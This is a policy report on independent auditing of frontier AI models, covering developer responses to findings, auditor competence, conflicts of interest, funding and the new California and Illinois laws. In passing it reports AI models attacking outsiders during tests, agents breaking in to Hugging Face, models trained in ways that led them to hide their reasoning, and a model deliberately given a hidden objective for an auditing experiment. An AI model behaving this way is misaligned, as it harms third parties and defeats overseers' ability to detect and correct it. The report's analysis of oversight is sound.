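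Of the adverse findings, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set beforehand. For each one, they looked for a specific and proportionate response by the company. To count, a response had to be a publicly documented and explicitly attributed mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They found none for 154 of the 179 findings (86.0%).

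Governments did not do much more than companies. The study found documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

### A missing response may be a private one

The 86% of significant findings counted as having no response may include some that companies acted on. If a university team publishes a jailbreak and the developer blocks it a week later without comment, the finding still counts as having no response. The same is true if the developer announces the fix without saying what prompted it, or deals with the problem while training its next model.

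Companies have several reasons to keep quiet about a fix. A detailed description can help attackers work out what the new safeguard misses, and crediting an outside team means admitting that the company's own staff missed the problem. If companies had privately fixed half of the 154 findings, the true response rate would be about 57% instead of 14%. The study can't show which figure is closer, so Casper and colleagues conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways that outsiders can attribute and verify.

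Timing also affects the count. The newest findings date from August 2026 and the study came out on November 18, so companies had less than four months to respond to them. A company that planned to fix a problem in its next model might not have released that model yet.

Whether a response is proportionate is partly a matter of judgement. If testers report a universal jailbreak and the company blocks the exact wording they used, one reader might call that a fix and another an evasion. A stricter reader would arrive at a figure above 86%.

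Other errors make companies look better than they are. The definition requires a company to document a mitigation, but not to show that it works. The study also starts from published findings, and some adverse findings are never published. GovAI points out that a clause letting a developer leave an assessment can keep bad results from the public, who may learn only that a review took place. Even without such a clause, the developer and the evaluator may disagree about what belongs in a public summary, which can delay the summary or remove important context from it.

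The policy figures similarly miss any influence that isn't made public. For example, if an outside test prompted the US government's request to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol, it would count as policy uptake only if someone published the connection.

The study is weak evidence about how often companies fix flaws, but good evidence that the public usually can't tell whether they have. That uncertainty is itself a problem, because a customer or legislator who reads about a dangerous flaw needs to know whether it is still there.

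### What a documented fix looks like

Some developers have publicly changed their models or safeguards after an outside finding. OpenAI revised GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after AISI broke them, but AISI could not check the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. The Belfer study's definition of a response is loose enough that this case probably meets it.

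Anthropic changed its training after METR reviewed the pilot sabotage report. This was a more substantial response than blocking an attack, because it affects every later model. But a developer can respond sincerely to a finding and still have the same problem a few models later, as Anthropic did with training pressure on its models' written reasoning.

The most complete public record is OpenAI's response to its assessors' recommendations on gpt-oss. It includes OpenAI's reasons for rejecting some of them, which readers can dispute. For assessments inside companies, GovAI recommends routinely making both the recommendations and the developer's responses public. It prefers detailed reports to summaries because the detail lets readers judge whether the proposed actions would solve the problem.

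*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a stricter procedure involving independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government would designate to assess AI systems. A company would have to document what it had done about a finding and why, and send this to the IVO and the public body overseeing it. The IVO would then retest the system in the settings where people use it and check whether the correction had caused related problems elsewhere.

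The proposal also addresses companies' worry about publicity. The developer and the oversight body would receive the full findings, including confidential material. A business that builds on a frontier model would learn how the model performs in its own product, but not the developer's trade secrets. Insights about recurring failures would be shared only in anonymous, aggregate form. An official could then confirm that a company had fixed a flaw without telling attackers how, though the public would still have to trust the official.

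### When New York City made audits compulsory

All of the responses described so far were voluntary. New York City made audits mandatory for a different kind of software, tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. The city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and it took effect in 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, the employer has published information about the audit, and candidates have received certain notices.

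The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each race and gender category by dividing the rate at which the tool selects people in that category by the rate for the most favoured category. If a tool selects 30% of male applicants and 21% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 0.21/0.30, or 0.7. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and still comply fully with Local Law 144, because none of the law's three conditions concerns the result, but it could face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

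Researchers from Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and Consumer Reports examined what employers did, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. They had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 18 employers (4.6%) had posted an audit and 13 (3.3%) had posted a notice. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count by Groves and colleagues that found only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

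*Null Compliance* takes its title from the difficulty of interpreting these numbers. The law lets employers decide whether it covers their software, so an employer with no posted audit may be breaking the law, may not use such software, or may have decided that its software isn't covered. The 18 audits would mean that nearly half of the employers using covered tools had complied if only a tenth of the 391 used them, but fewer than one in twenty if all of them did. The Belfer study has the same problem with companies that say nothing.

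A regulator can investigate why a document is missing, which students can't do, but New York City's regulator apparently did not do this well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's enforcement of the AI hiring law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the audit called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and how accurately it reviewed compliance. AI Audits USA, an information site, reports that the department reviewed 32 companies and flagged one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible breaches in the same group. The department has since promised to enforce the law more actively.

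The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* uses the law as a warning to people now drafting rules for AI assessment. It says the law's scope was apparently too narrow to change employers' behavior much, and that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public.

Some of this would not happen with frontier models. A law can define which models it covers by the computing power used in training. There are only a few frontier developers, all well known, so journalists would notice if OpenAI failed to publish a required audit. Frontier developers have also built the models they must answer for, whereas most New York employers buy their hiring software from someone else and may not know how it works.

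Discretion over scope could still return in less obvious ways. A developer might decide that a new version is too similar to the last one to need an audit, or that a model only its own staff use doesn't count. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that New York's rules left the auditor to decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Those questions are much harder for a frontier model, which has no single calculation equivalent to the impact ratio.

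Enforcement is the most worrying part of the comparison. City officials mainly had to check whether a document was on a website and contained the right information, and they apparently missed most of the possible breaches. An inexperienced regulator would find it much harder to judge whether a developer had really repaired a classifier.

The law's most relevant gap for frontier AI is that it did not require employers to act on bad results. It required them only to measure bias and publish the results, on the theory that publicity would push employers to fix the problem. Frontier developers already publish many unflattering results about their models, and the Belfer count gives little reason to think that publicity alone reliably produces a visible response.

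### Who has to prove that a model is safe?

Some people who campaign for a ban on superintelligence think evaluations make this situation worse. They argue that finding a model dangerous is useful only if a law stops the company from building or releasing it. Without such a law, they say, evaluators are doing free testing for companies that can do what they like with the results.

The campaigners' deeper objection concerns the burden of proof. In 2023 many leading AI scientists warned that AI could cause human extinction. The campaigners say that when experts disagree about whether a project might kill everyone, the people running it should have to show that it won't. Under evaluations, they argue, companies may continue by default, and an outsider with limited time and access has to show that a particular model is dangerous before anyone even discusses stopping. If the outsider finds nothing,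 the company continues, even though evaluators themselves say that their tests can't establish that a model is safe.

An evaluator who truthfully tells a minister that a model can't yet cause a catastrophe may still leave the minister less alarmed than the longer-term outlook warrants.

Defenders of evaluation reply that the law already requires more than the critics admit, since the European Union and several American states have imposed duties on frontier developers. They also argue that legislators are reluctant to ban dangerous capabilities if nobody knows how to measure them, so working tests and experienced testers make a strict law easier to pass.

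American drug law is the favourite precedent of those who defend shifting the burden of proof. For a long time anyone could sell almost any medicine unless the government showed that it did harm. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed about a hundred people, Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before sale. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, it also required evidence of effectiveness. The defenders conclude that a burden of proof can move once public opinion and the necessary institutions are ready. A critic could answer that it moved only after people had died, and that waiting for deaths would be too late if the feared accident is extinction.

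The Belfer figures support the first part of the critics' case, since one binding action in three and a half years is very close to none. They don't show that evaluations are to blame, because nobody knows whether governments would have passed stricter laws without evaluators. At least some of the findings reached policymakers, as the defenders would expect early on.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show that the burden of proof can shift to the reviewer even when a company has formally accepted it by arguing its own case. In the May 2026 review, METR used other evidence to agree with a conclusion that Anthropic had not adequately supported, in effect supplying the missing proof itself. If the burden had really rested on Anthropic, the company would have had to provide better evidence before continuing.

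METR was right to report what it believed, since a reviewer who knows that the risk is low should say so. The gap is that no rule attached any consequence to METR's judgement that the evidence was inadequate.

### Follow-up in drugs, aviation and finance

Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that companies would respond to risks more consistently if AI had similar formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. American rules for drugs, aviation and finance provide these mechanisms in three quite different ways.

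When inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) find serious violations at a drug factory, the agency can send the company a public warning letter. The company normally has 15 working days to reply in writing, and it must explain how it will correct the violations and keep them from recurring. The FDA may issue a close-out letter, but only after verifying that the company has made the corrections, usually by inspecting the factory again. If the company doesn't make them, the FDA can go to court to have products seized or production stopped.

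In US aviation, different agencies investigate accidents and regulate aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates, can recommend changes but can't order anyone to adopt them. The law requires the Secretary of Transportation to respond in writing within 90 days to each recommendation addressed to the department. The Secretary must say whether the department will adopt it fully, partly or not at all, and give reasons for any refusal. The Federal Aviation Administration, which is part of the department, can then issue an airworthiness directive, and nobody may legally fly an affected aircraft that doesn't comply.

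In finance, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 uses the threat of publicity. It set up a board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. If the board criticises a firm's quality controls, that part of its report stays confidential for 12 months and becomes public only if the firm hasn't dealt with the criticism to the board's satisfaction by then.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported in July 2026 that the industry and the administration could soon agree on an American AI regulator like FINRA, a private organisation that supervises stockbrokers under a government agency and can fine or expel them. The article argues that whether such a body works will depend on design choices, including whether companies must respond to findings.

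The aviation rule would probably be the easiest to copy, because most AI evaluators, like accident investigators, have expertise but no power to give orders. Legislators could impose a duty to reply in writing without first agreeing on how dangerous a model must be before someone stops it. Companies could still reject findings they thought were wrong. The duty would also remove much of the uncertainty in the Belfer count, since a company that had fixed a problem privately would have to say so, at least to an official.

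The deadlines would have to be shorter. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and previewed GPT-5.6 Sol in late June, so a reply to a finding about GPT-5.5 could have met a 90-day deadline and still arrived after the preview. The FDA's deadline of 15 working days would suit AI companies better, at least for flaws in safeguards. A finding about a model's underlying goals might take months of research to answer, so a company could reasonably reply with a plan and temporary restrictions.

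The Sarbanes–Oxley Act gives audit firms a year to fix quality-control problems before the regulator makes them public. A year is far too long for AI, but a shorter deadline would be useful for jailbreaks. An evaluator could give the developer a few weeks to repair the safeguards, then publish the finding if the repair failed a retest. Security researchers already handle software flaws in much the same way.

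A mandatory retest, like the FDA's, would be the most expensive of these duties but also the most informative. Under the FDA's rule, the GPT-5.5 finding would have stayed open, even after OpenAI described its changes, until AISI had a working copy of the final version and had tried to break it again.

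## What qualifies an auditor

In most places, anyone can call themselves an AI auditor. In September 2026, California enacted two laws meant to change this. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors, and SB 813 lets a state agency designate auditors with proven expertise as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that this was a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits".

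Auditors need the skill to find problems, enough independence to report them, and safe ways of handling secrets and dangerous models. Somebody also has to be able to disqualify bad auditors. Existing rules cover independence in far more detail than skill.

### Competence

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise in every role on the development team. He argues that a team can't audit a job that none of its members has done. For example, an auditor who has never trained a model may not know that a company can accidentally teach it to hide its reasoning, and so may never ask whether that happened.

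The rule would be very hard to meet if taken literally. Frontier developers employ specialists in data, training, chips, security, product design and many other fields, while METR assessed the pace of Anthropic's research with the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. Krywko also notes that qualified people are hard to find. The rule is more practical if it covers only the jobs relevant to the claim being audited. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations without a wide enough range of expertise subcontract or form consortia.

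A complete audit requires at least five kinds of skill. Auditors need to know the subject, because someone who isn't a chemist can tell that an answer about a nerve agent is detailed but not whether it is right. They need skill in elicitation, because a tester who prompts a model badly will underestimate what it can do. They also need to know statistics, computer security and how to audit an organisation, which includes reading logs, sampling records and comparing what staff do with what the rules require. Accounting and certification firms have long experience of auditing organisations, but most have much less subject knowledge and skill in elicitation. METR and Apollo Research tend to be stronger in those two areas and less experienced in auditing organisations.

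An evaluator can easily get the statistics wrong, even on a simple test. Suppose a model answers about half the questions correctly on a 33-question weapons test, the size of one private set that Anthropic has used. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/33), or about 8.7 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 33% to 67%. For a margin of five points either way, the evaluator would need about 385 questions. Running the same 33 questions ten times would average out the randomness in the model's answers, but not the error from the choice of questions.

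Repetition is still necessary for other reasons. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813, points out in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that the same input can produce different outputs, and a system that passed last month may behave differently today.

The closest thing to a shared syllabus for auditors is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It advises evaluators to define what they want to measure, work out how many questions they need, and check automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample. Evaluators who adjust their prompts to get better results should record each change, the reason for it and its effect. The network warns that evaluators can tune their prompts so closely to a test that the score overstates the model's ability.

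But the guidance covers only automated tests built by others. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, tests of a model's tendencies, studies with human participants, and even the interpretation of results. The network sensibly expects new evaluators to start with automated tests, but someone who mastered the whole document would still be unprepared for most of what METR or the UK's AI Security Institute does.

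### Ownership, other business and job offers

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. It rules out evaluations in which the developer has organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest in a checklist. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) compares AEF-1 with conflict-of-interest policies in medicine and science and finds several gaps.

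AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling its evaluator but does not bar the company's rivals from doing so, although the evaluator must disclose a rival's shareholding. The interpretability company Goodfire, one of the assessors OpenAI took on in November, received an investment from Anthropic in 2025. If Anthropic still has the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it but could continue as an assessor. Bak-Coleman notes that nothing public shows whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A small shareholding probably gives it none, but an assessor may have a reason to be harsh on a company that competes with its part-owner.

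When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write medical guidelines, an expert with a tie to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations that tie affects. AI evaluators could copy this by letting an expert with a conflict of interest run tests but not write the conclusions.

Another gap concerns evaluators' past and prospective jobs. The AEF-1 checklist includes the question of whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the developer last week, or who has an offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman reports that METR's team for its autumn assessment of Anthropic included someone who was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR correctly answered no to the question. Bak-Coleman links to METR's own published disclosures, so METR did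 not hide the talks, but the standard let the person stay on the team.

Two of Bak-Coleman's other cases involve past work for OpenAI. A researcher who had consulted for the company later helped write an evaluation of GPT-4o, and a former employee joined METR and worked on its spring report, which covered OpenAI. The journal PNAS treats competing interests as relevant for 48 months.

Bak-Coleman concludes that AEF-1 makes captured evaluations look independent. His cases are good evidence that evaluators can follow the standard and still have serious conflicts of interest, but they are not evidence that any of these conflicts changed a result.

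California's registry law is stricter about auditors' employment with the companies they audit. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may seek, negotiate for or accept a job with a company while taking part in an audit of it. Auditors also can't assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company in a role with material responsibility for the matter under audit. If the law had applied to the METR assessment, it would have kept the job-seeker off the team.

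The legislature weakened one rule before passing the bill. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. Under the final version, auditors can negotiate a job with the company as soon as they sign the report, and start work days later. An auditor who hopes for such a job has a reason to write a favorable report, even if they have told nobody.

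Longer bans would make it harder to follow Chiodo's advice, because the people who know a developer's jobs best have usually just left one of those jobs. Someone who had been away from frontier training for four years would also have missed most of what an auditor now needs to understand. The PNAS rule avoids the problem by requiring disclosure instead of exclusion. A reasonable compromise for AI would be to have auditors disclose several years of past work, keep them off audits of anything they built, and restore California's 12-month ban on jobs after an audit.

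Evaluators can also lose their independence through other business with the developer. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal the following year, and Congress then banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The ban in AB 1405 is narrower and covers auditing one's own work, so a consultancy could not audit a monitoring system it had designed for Anthropic. It could probably still audit a system it had not designed, even if it did other business with Anthropic, unless the agency decided that the relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement.

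### Who pays

In most audits, the company under audit chooses the auditor, negotiates the scope and pays. An auditor who reports too many problems may not get the next contract, and a company that dislikes one auditor can look for another. Brundage and colleagues want compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and standard terms of engagement to prevent companies from shopping around for a favorable auditor. They also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies.

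The best evidence that how auditors are paid affects what they report comes from a two-year experiment that the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with factories in Gujarat, India. Normally each factory chose and paid its own environmental auditor, and the auditors often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people recheck some of the readings. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

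The researchers changed how auditors were paid, chosen and checked all at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. AI audits may also be harder to check, because two honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model has dangerous aims, whereas a second inspector can remeasure the smoke from a chimney. Random assignment would be hard to copy in a field with so few qualified evaluators, but paying them from a central pool would be easier.

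Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common assessment fund. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, would convene the founding members and supply the first money. An evaluator's income would then depend less on satisfying any one company. But if the companies jointly controlled the fund, they could still withhold money from an evaluator they all disliked, so someone else would have to decide who gets funded.

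The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a new body to handle accreditation and funding. It argues that safety claims still rely entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. This is overstated, since METR has tested Chinese models without the developers' involvement, but companies do select the evaluators for nearly all the work that requires special access.

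Charitable funding lets METR decline payment from developers, but Tech Policy Press calls such funding unpredictable and too small for a large system of evaluators. By contrast, the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets an IVO charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. This condition prevents the most obvious form of influence, but an IVO could still favor a company in the hope of a renewed contract.

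American accounting reform suggests another option, which would need no new fund. Listed companies still pay their auditors, but since 2002 independent directors, rather than the managers whose work is audited, have hired them. An AI developer with a board committee for safety could already do the same.

None of these arrangements deals with access, which some evaluators value more than money. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't prevent a developer from using the promise of future access to influence a current evaluation.

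### The dispute over effective altruism

Some objections to current evaluators concern their beliefs and friendships. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics had singled out evaluators, including individuals at METR, for close ties to the companies they would be policing and to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Many effective altruists regard advanced AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. Some White House officials and AI executives also consider the existing groups too closely tied to the top companies.

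Her main example is METR's investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. One of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to join METR.

METR responded that it takes no funding from frontier developers, and a spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials said the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the companies are well suited to evaluating models.

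The answer about the board seat deals with the overlap between the two roles. A rule covering pending appointments would also have required METR to say whether discussions about the seat began during the investigation. The answer about funding leaves out donors. Bak-Coleman argues that evaluators can comply with AEF-1 without disclosing their donors' stakes in AI companies, and that the Forum's members have substantial ties to the industry through billionaires and their foundations. Requiring evaluators to publish their large donors' AI holdings would settle much of this with little effort.

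The two complaints imply opposite errors. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe might exaggerate a model's dangers, while someone with friends or family connected to the company might play them down. METR's published conclusions don't fit either pattern well. It has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low but called the company's evidence inadequate. This record is mildly reassuring about METR but is little evidence about other evaluators.

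Conflict-of-interest rules deal with money, jobs and relatives, and they would work badly if applied to beliefs. Excluding everyone who worries about AI catastrophe would remove many of the people who have studied it most. The proposed replacements also have interests. Curi mentions consultancies such as Booz Allen, which evaluates AI systems for clients, and Elon Musk's suggestion that American and Chinese developers review one another's models. A better remedy is to have evaluators of different backgrounds check the same claim and publish where they disagree.

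### Secrets, hazardous findings and containment

Evaluators may handle trade secrets, instructions for making weapons, and models with their safeguards switched off. A leak of any of these could do more harm than the evaluation prevents.

Under its rules for hazardous findings, SecureBio withholds material that appears on a list of biological content that models should refuse to provide, or that it judges hazardous after consulting academics, civil society and governments. Developers can't use redactions to hide poor performance or unfavourable results, and SecureBio indicates whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. It also keeps some test questions private so developers can't train on them.

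In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a general rule on confidential information as part of a model law for advanced AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes the proposal. Evaluators could not copy, keep or disclose confidential information, such as a model's architecture or size, but would otherwise generally be free to publish their findings, including concerns about how the developer behaved during the review. This would give evaluators more freedom than the contracts Anthropic and OpenAI had been using, although how much they could publish would depend largely on who decides what counts as confidential.

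California's legislature did less on confidentiality and security than on independence. An earlier version of AB 1405 restricted the disclosure of confidential information, but the enacted version has no such rule for ordinary registered auditors. SB 813 lists cybersecurity lapses among the grounds the state must consider when deciding whether to suspend an independent verification organization (IVO).

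Neither California law mentions containment, which means keeping the model under test away from real systems. In 2026, models attacked outsiders during tests run by the AI Security Institute and by a partner of Anthropic, which makes this omission hard to defend. Whether an auditor qualifies should depend partly on whether it can stop a model during a test. An inspector could check this in an afternoon by running a harmless program that tries to reach the internet.

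### Six instruments compared

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who have signed it to use "adequately qualified" outside evaluators in many cases. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from 2025, sets requirements for firms that certify companies' AI management systems, meaning their policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI. ISACA, a professional association for technology auditors, offers a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit to people who already hold an auditing credential.

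| Instrument | Competence | Independence | Secure handling | Who can remove an auditor | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Sets operating conditions, not qualifications | No control by the developer; disclosure of conflicts | Evaluators such as SecureBio add rules of their own | Nobody; evaluators complete the checklist themselves | Process |
| EU Code of Practice | Expertise in the risk, and skill and experience in evaluating models | No managerial, financial or operational influence by the developer | Security protocols and a promise to protect confidential information | Nobody directly; the EU's AI Office is developing a score | Skill, judged mainly by past work |
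| AB 1405 | The team must have the necessary skills between them; no exam | No impairing interests, self-review or job talks during an audit | No separate rule | The state agency, with accountants referred to their own board | Process |
| SB 813 | Technical staff; the state examines qualifications and methods | No dependence on the company; pay can't depend on results | Cybersecurity lapses count against an IVO | The state agency | Skill, if the final criteria are demanding |
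| ISO/IEC 42006 | Auditors must know AI management systems | Impartiality rules; no consulting for clients on the system they certify | Confidentiality of client information | National accreditation bodies | Mostly process |
| ISACA certificate | A multiple-choice exam | A code of ethics | Confidentiality under the code | ISACA | Knowledge |

The EU comes closest to assessing the skill that frontier testing needs. On July 15, its AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, showed experts from 19 organisations a draft system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that the experts asked for clearer scoring and clearer criteria on financial and management independence. The Commission chose the participants partly for their experience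 in evaluating such models, which made them the people most likely to spot criteria that make no sense, but also meant that some of them were commenting on how officials would later grade them.

Requiring a high score from evaluators could reduce outside testing under the Code, because a developer that searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one may go ahead without one. This could happen if the AI Office set a standard that only three organisations met, and all three were busy. The AI Office says its current views may change as the field develops.

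ISO/IEC 42006 is the most mature of the six as a way of supervising auditors, since it builds on decades of practice in certifying quality and security management. But a firm accredited under it checks whether a company has a sound process for managing AI, so a developer could assign every risk an owner, review its policies on time and earn its certificate, yet still release a model that is easy to jailbreak.

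ISACA's exam tests individuals, and a candidate who passes has shown some knowledge of AI governance, operations and audit methods. It doesn't require candidates to elicit a hidden ability or break a filter. That is fine for someone auditing a bank's chatbot, but a pass would be very little evidence that the person could test GPT-6.2 Astra.

AB 1405 requires auditors to be competent but does not measure their competence. Auditors send the state a list of their certificates, a description of up to 500 words and a standard operating procedure, including the grounds for any claims they make about accuracy. The state publishes this information next to a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Auditors must display their registration number in their advertising, and customers may overlook the notice and treat the number as a mark of quality.

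AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its requirements on independence and competence if they follow their own profession's standards. Those standards require accountants to be competent for the work they accept, but largely let the firm decide whether it knows enough about AI.

A practical exam would close much of the gap. An examiner could plant a flaw in a model, such as a hidden goal, and see which candidates find it. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and gave it to four teams. Three teams found the objective, and the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. An exam would therefore have to give every candidate the same access, or it would partly measure access instead of skill. Examiners would also need to plant a new flaw each time.

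### Who can strike an auditor off

An evaluator that does careless work on a frontier model currently risks little beyond its reputation and its next invitation. California's registry opens by January 1, 2029, after which nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. Anyone will be able to report an auditor's misconduct to the state. The agency can investigate and, after giving the auditor notice and a chance to correct the problem, remove it from the registry. Auditors must keep their evidence for ten years and can't punish employees who report them, which should give investigators evidence to examine.

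A "covered" audit checks internal controls needed to comply with state law, so voluntary capability tests like METR's probably don't count. An evaluator removed from the registry could presumably keep testing models for danger.

SB 813 gives the state until January 1, 2028 to publish criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) and procedures for suspending them. Grounds for suspension include weak cybersecurity, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and misleading statements in reports. The law requires the state to consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Since no company has to hire an IVO, losing the designation may do an auditor little harm.

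An earlier version of the bill, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have let developers of certified models claim a presumption of reasonable care when sued over an injury. That would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, and probably to prefer lenient certifiers. Under the final law, a court can consider an audit but need not treat it as decisive.

### An overseer modelled on accounting

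Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created through the Sarbanes–Oxley Act to inspect audit firms. The board could also register those firms and fine or bar them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, had to approve the board's standards, and listed companies and brokers funded the board through a compulsory fee.

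The AI version would be a non-profit body with similar authority. The government would have the final say on its standards, but the body would work at the speed of the private sector and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues would pair it with tiered certificates and endorsements for specialities. An organisation might then qualify to test biological risks but not to review a company's security. This would suit real evaluators much better than a single pass or fail. Brundage and colleagues also want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public analysis of how good audits are. Insurers would be useful here because they lose money if a lenient audit hides a risk they have insured.

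The paper's 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be among the first organisations such a body inspected. They are proposing to be supervised, but also to help shape a system that could favour established evaluators over newcomers.

The overseer would face the same shortage of experts as the auditors. To check an audit of a frontier model, its inspectors would have to repeat some of the tests, which takes people who could work as auditors themselves. The overseer would also find it hard to use its most severe penalty, barring an auditor. When Arthur Andersen stopped auditing in 2002, four other large accounting firms could take over its clients. But METR carried out all five published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and no other organization has yet shown that it could do the next one if the overseer barred METR.

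## What the law requires in different jurisdictions

California's new laws regulate AI auditors but do not require frontier developers to hire one. A draft of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, required a yearly independent audit, but the final version left it out, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026. It is the first American state law to require outside audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

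### Illinois: auditing a company's own promises

The Illinois act covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose corporate group had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. From January 1, 2028, each developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The developer must explain in it how it handles catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover ten topics, including danger thresholds, the security of model weights, the company's internal use of its models, and its use of outside assessors.

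Starting the same day, the developer must hire a third party once a year to check whether it has complied with these requirements. Because the developer writes the framework, it largely decides what the auditor will check. If the developer promises in its framework that outside biologists will test every new model, the auditor has to find out whether they did. If it promises only to consult outside experts where appropriate, it might still pass without consulting anyone. The developer can also rewrite the framework during the year, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

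The act doesn't require anyone outside the company to test a model. When a large developer releases a model, it must summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, but reporting that none were involved appears to be lawful.

Auditors are entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The act gives them no express right to question staff or run their own tests. For security reasons, the developer can require them to read documents on its premises and forbid them to copy anything or take notes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards". This requirement will be awkward to apply because, according to Brundage and colleagues, the field did not yet exist in December 2025.

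The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may make redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what it removed as far as those concerns allow.

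Officials who ask to see the report are entitled only to a redacted version, and DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full text. But the act exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through a lawsuit. Developers must keep the full report for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

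An audit that finds problems has no automatic consequence. Under the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text, only the Attorney General can sue a developer for skipping the audit or breaking its own framework. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is trivial.

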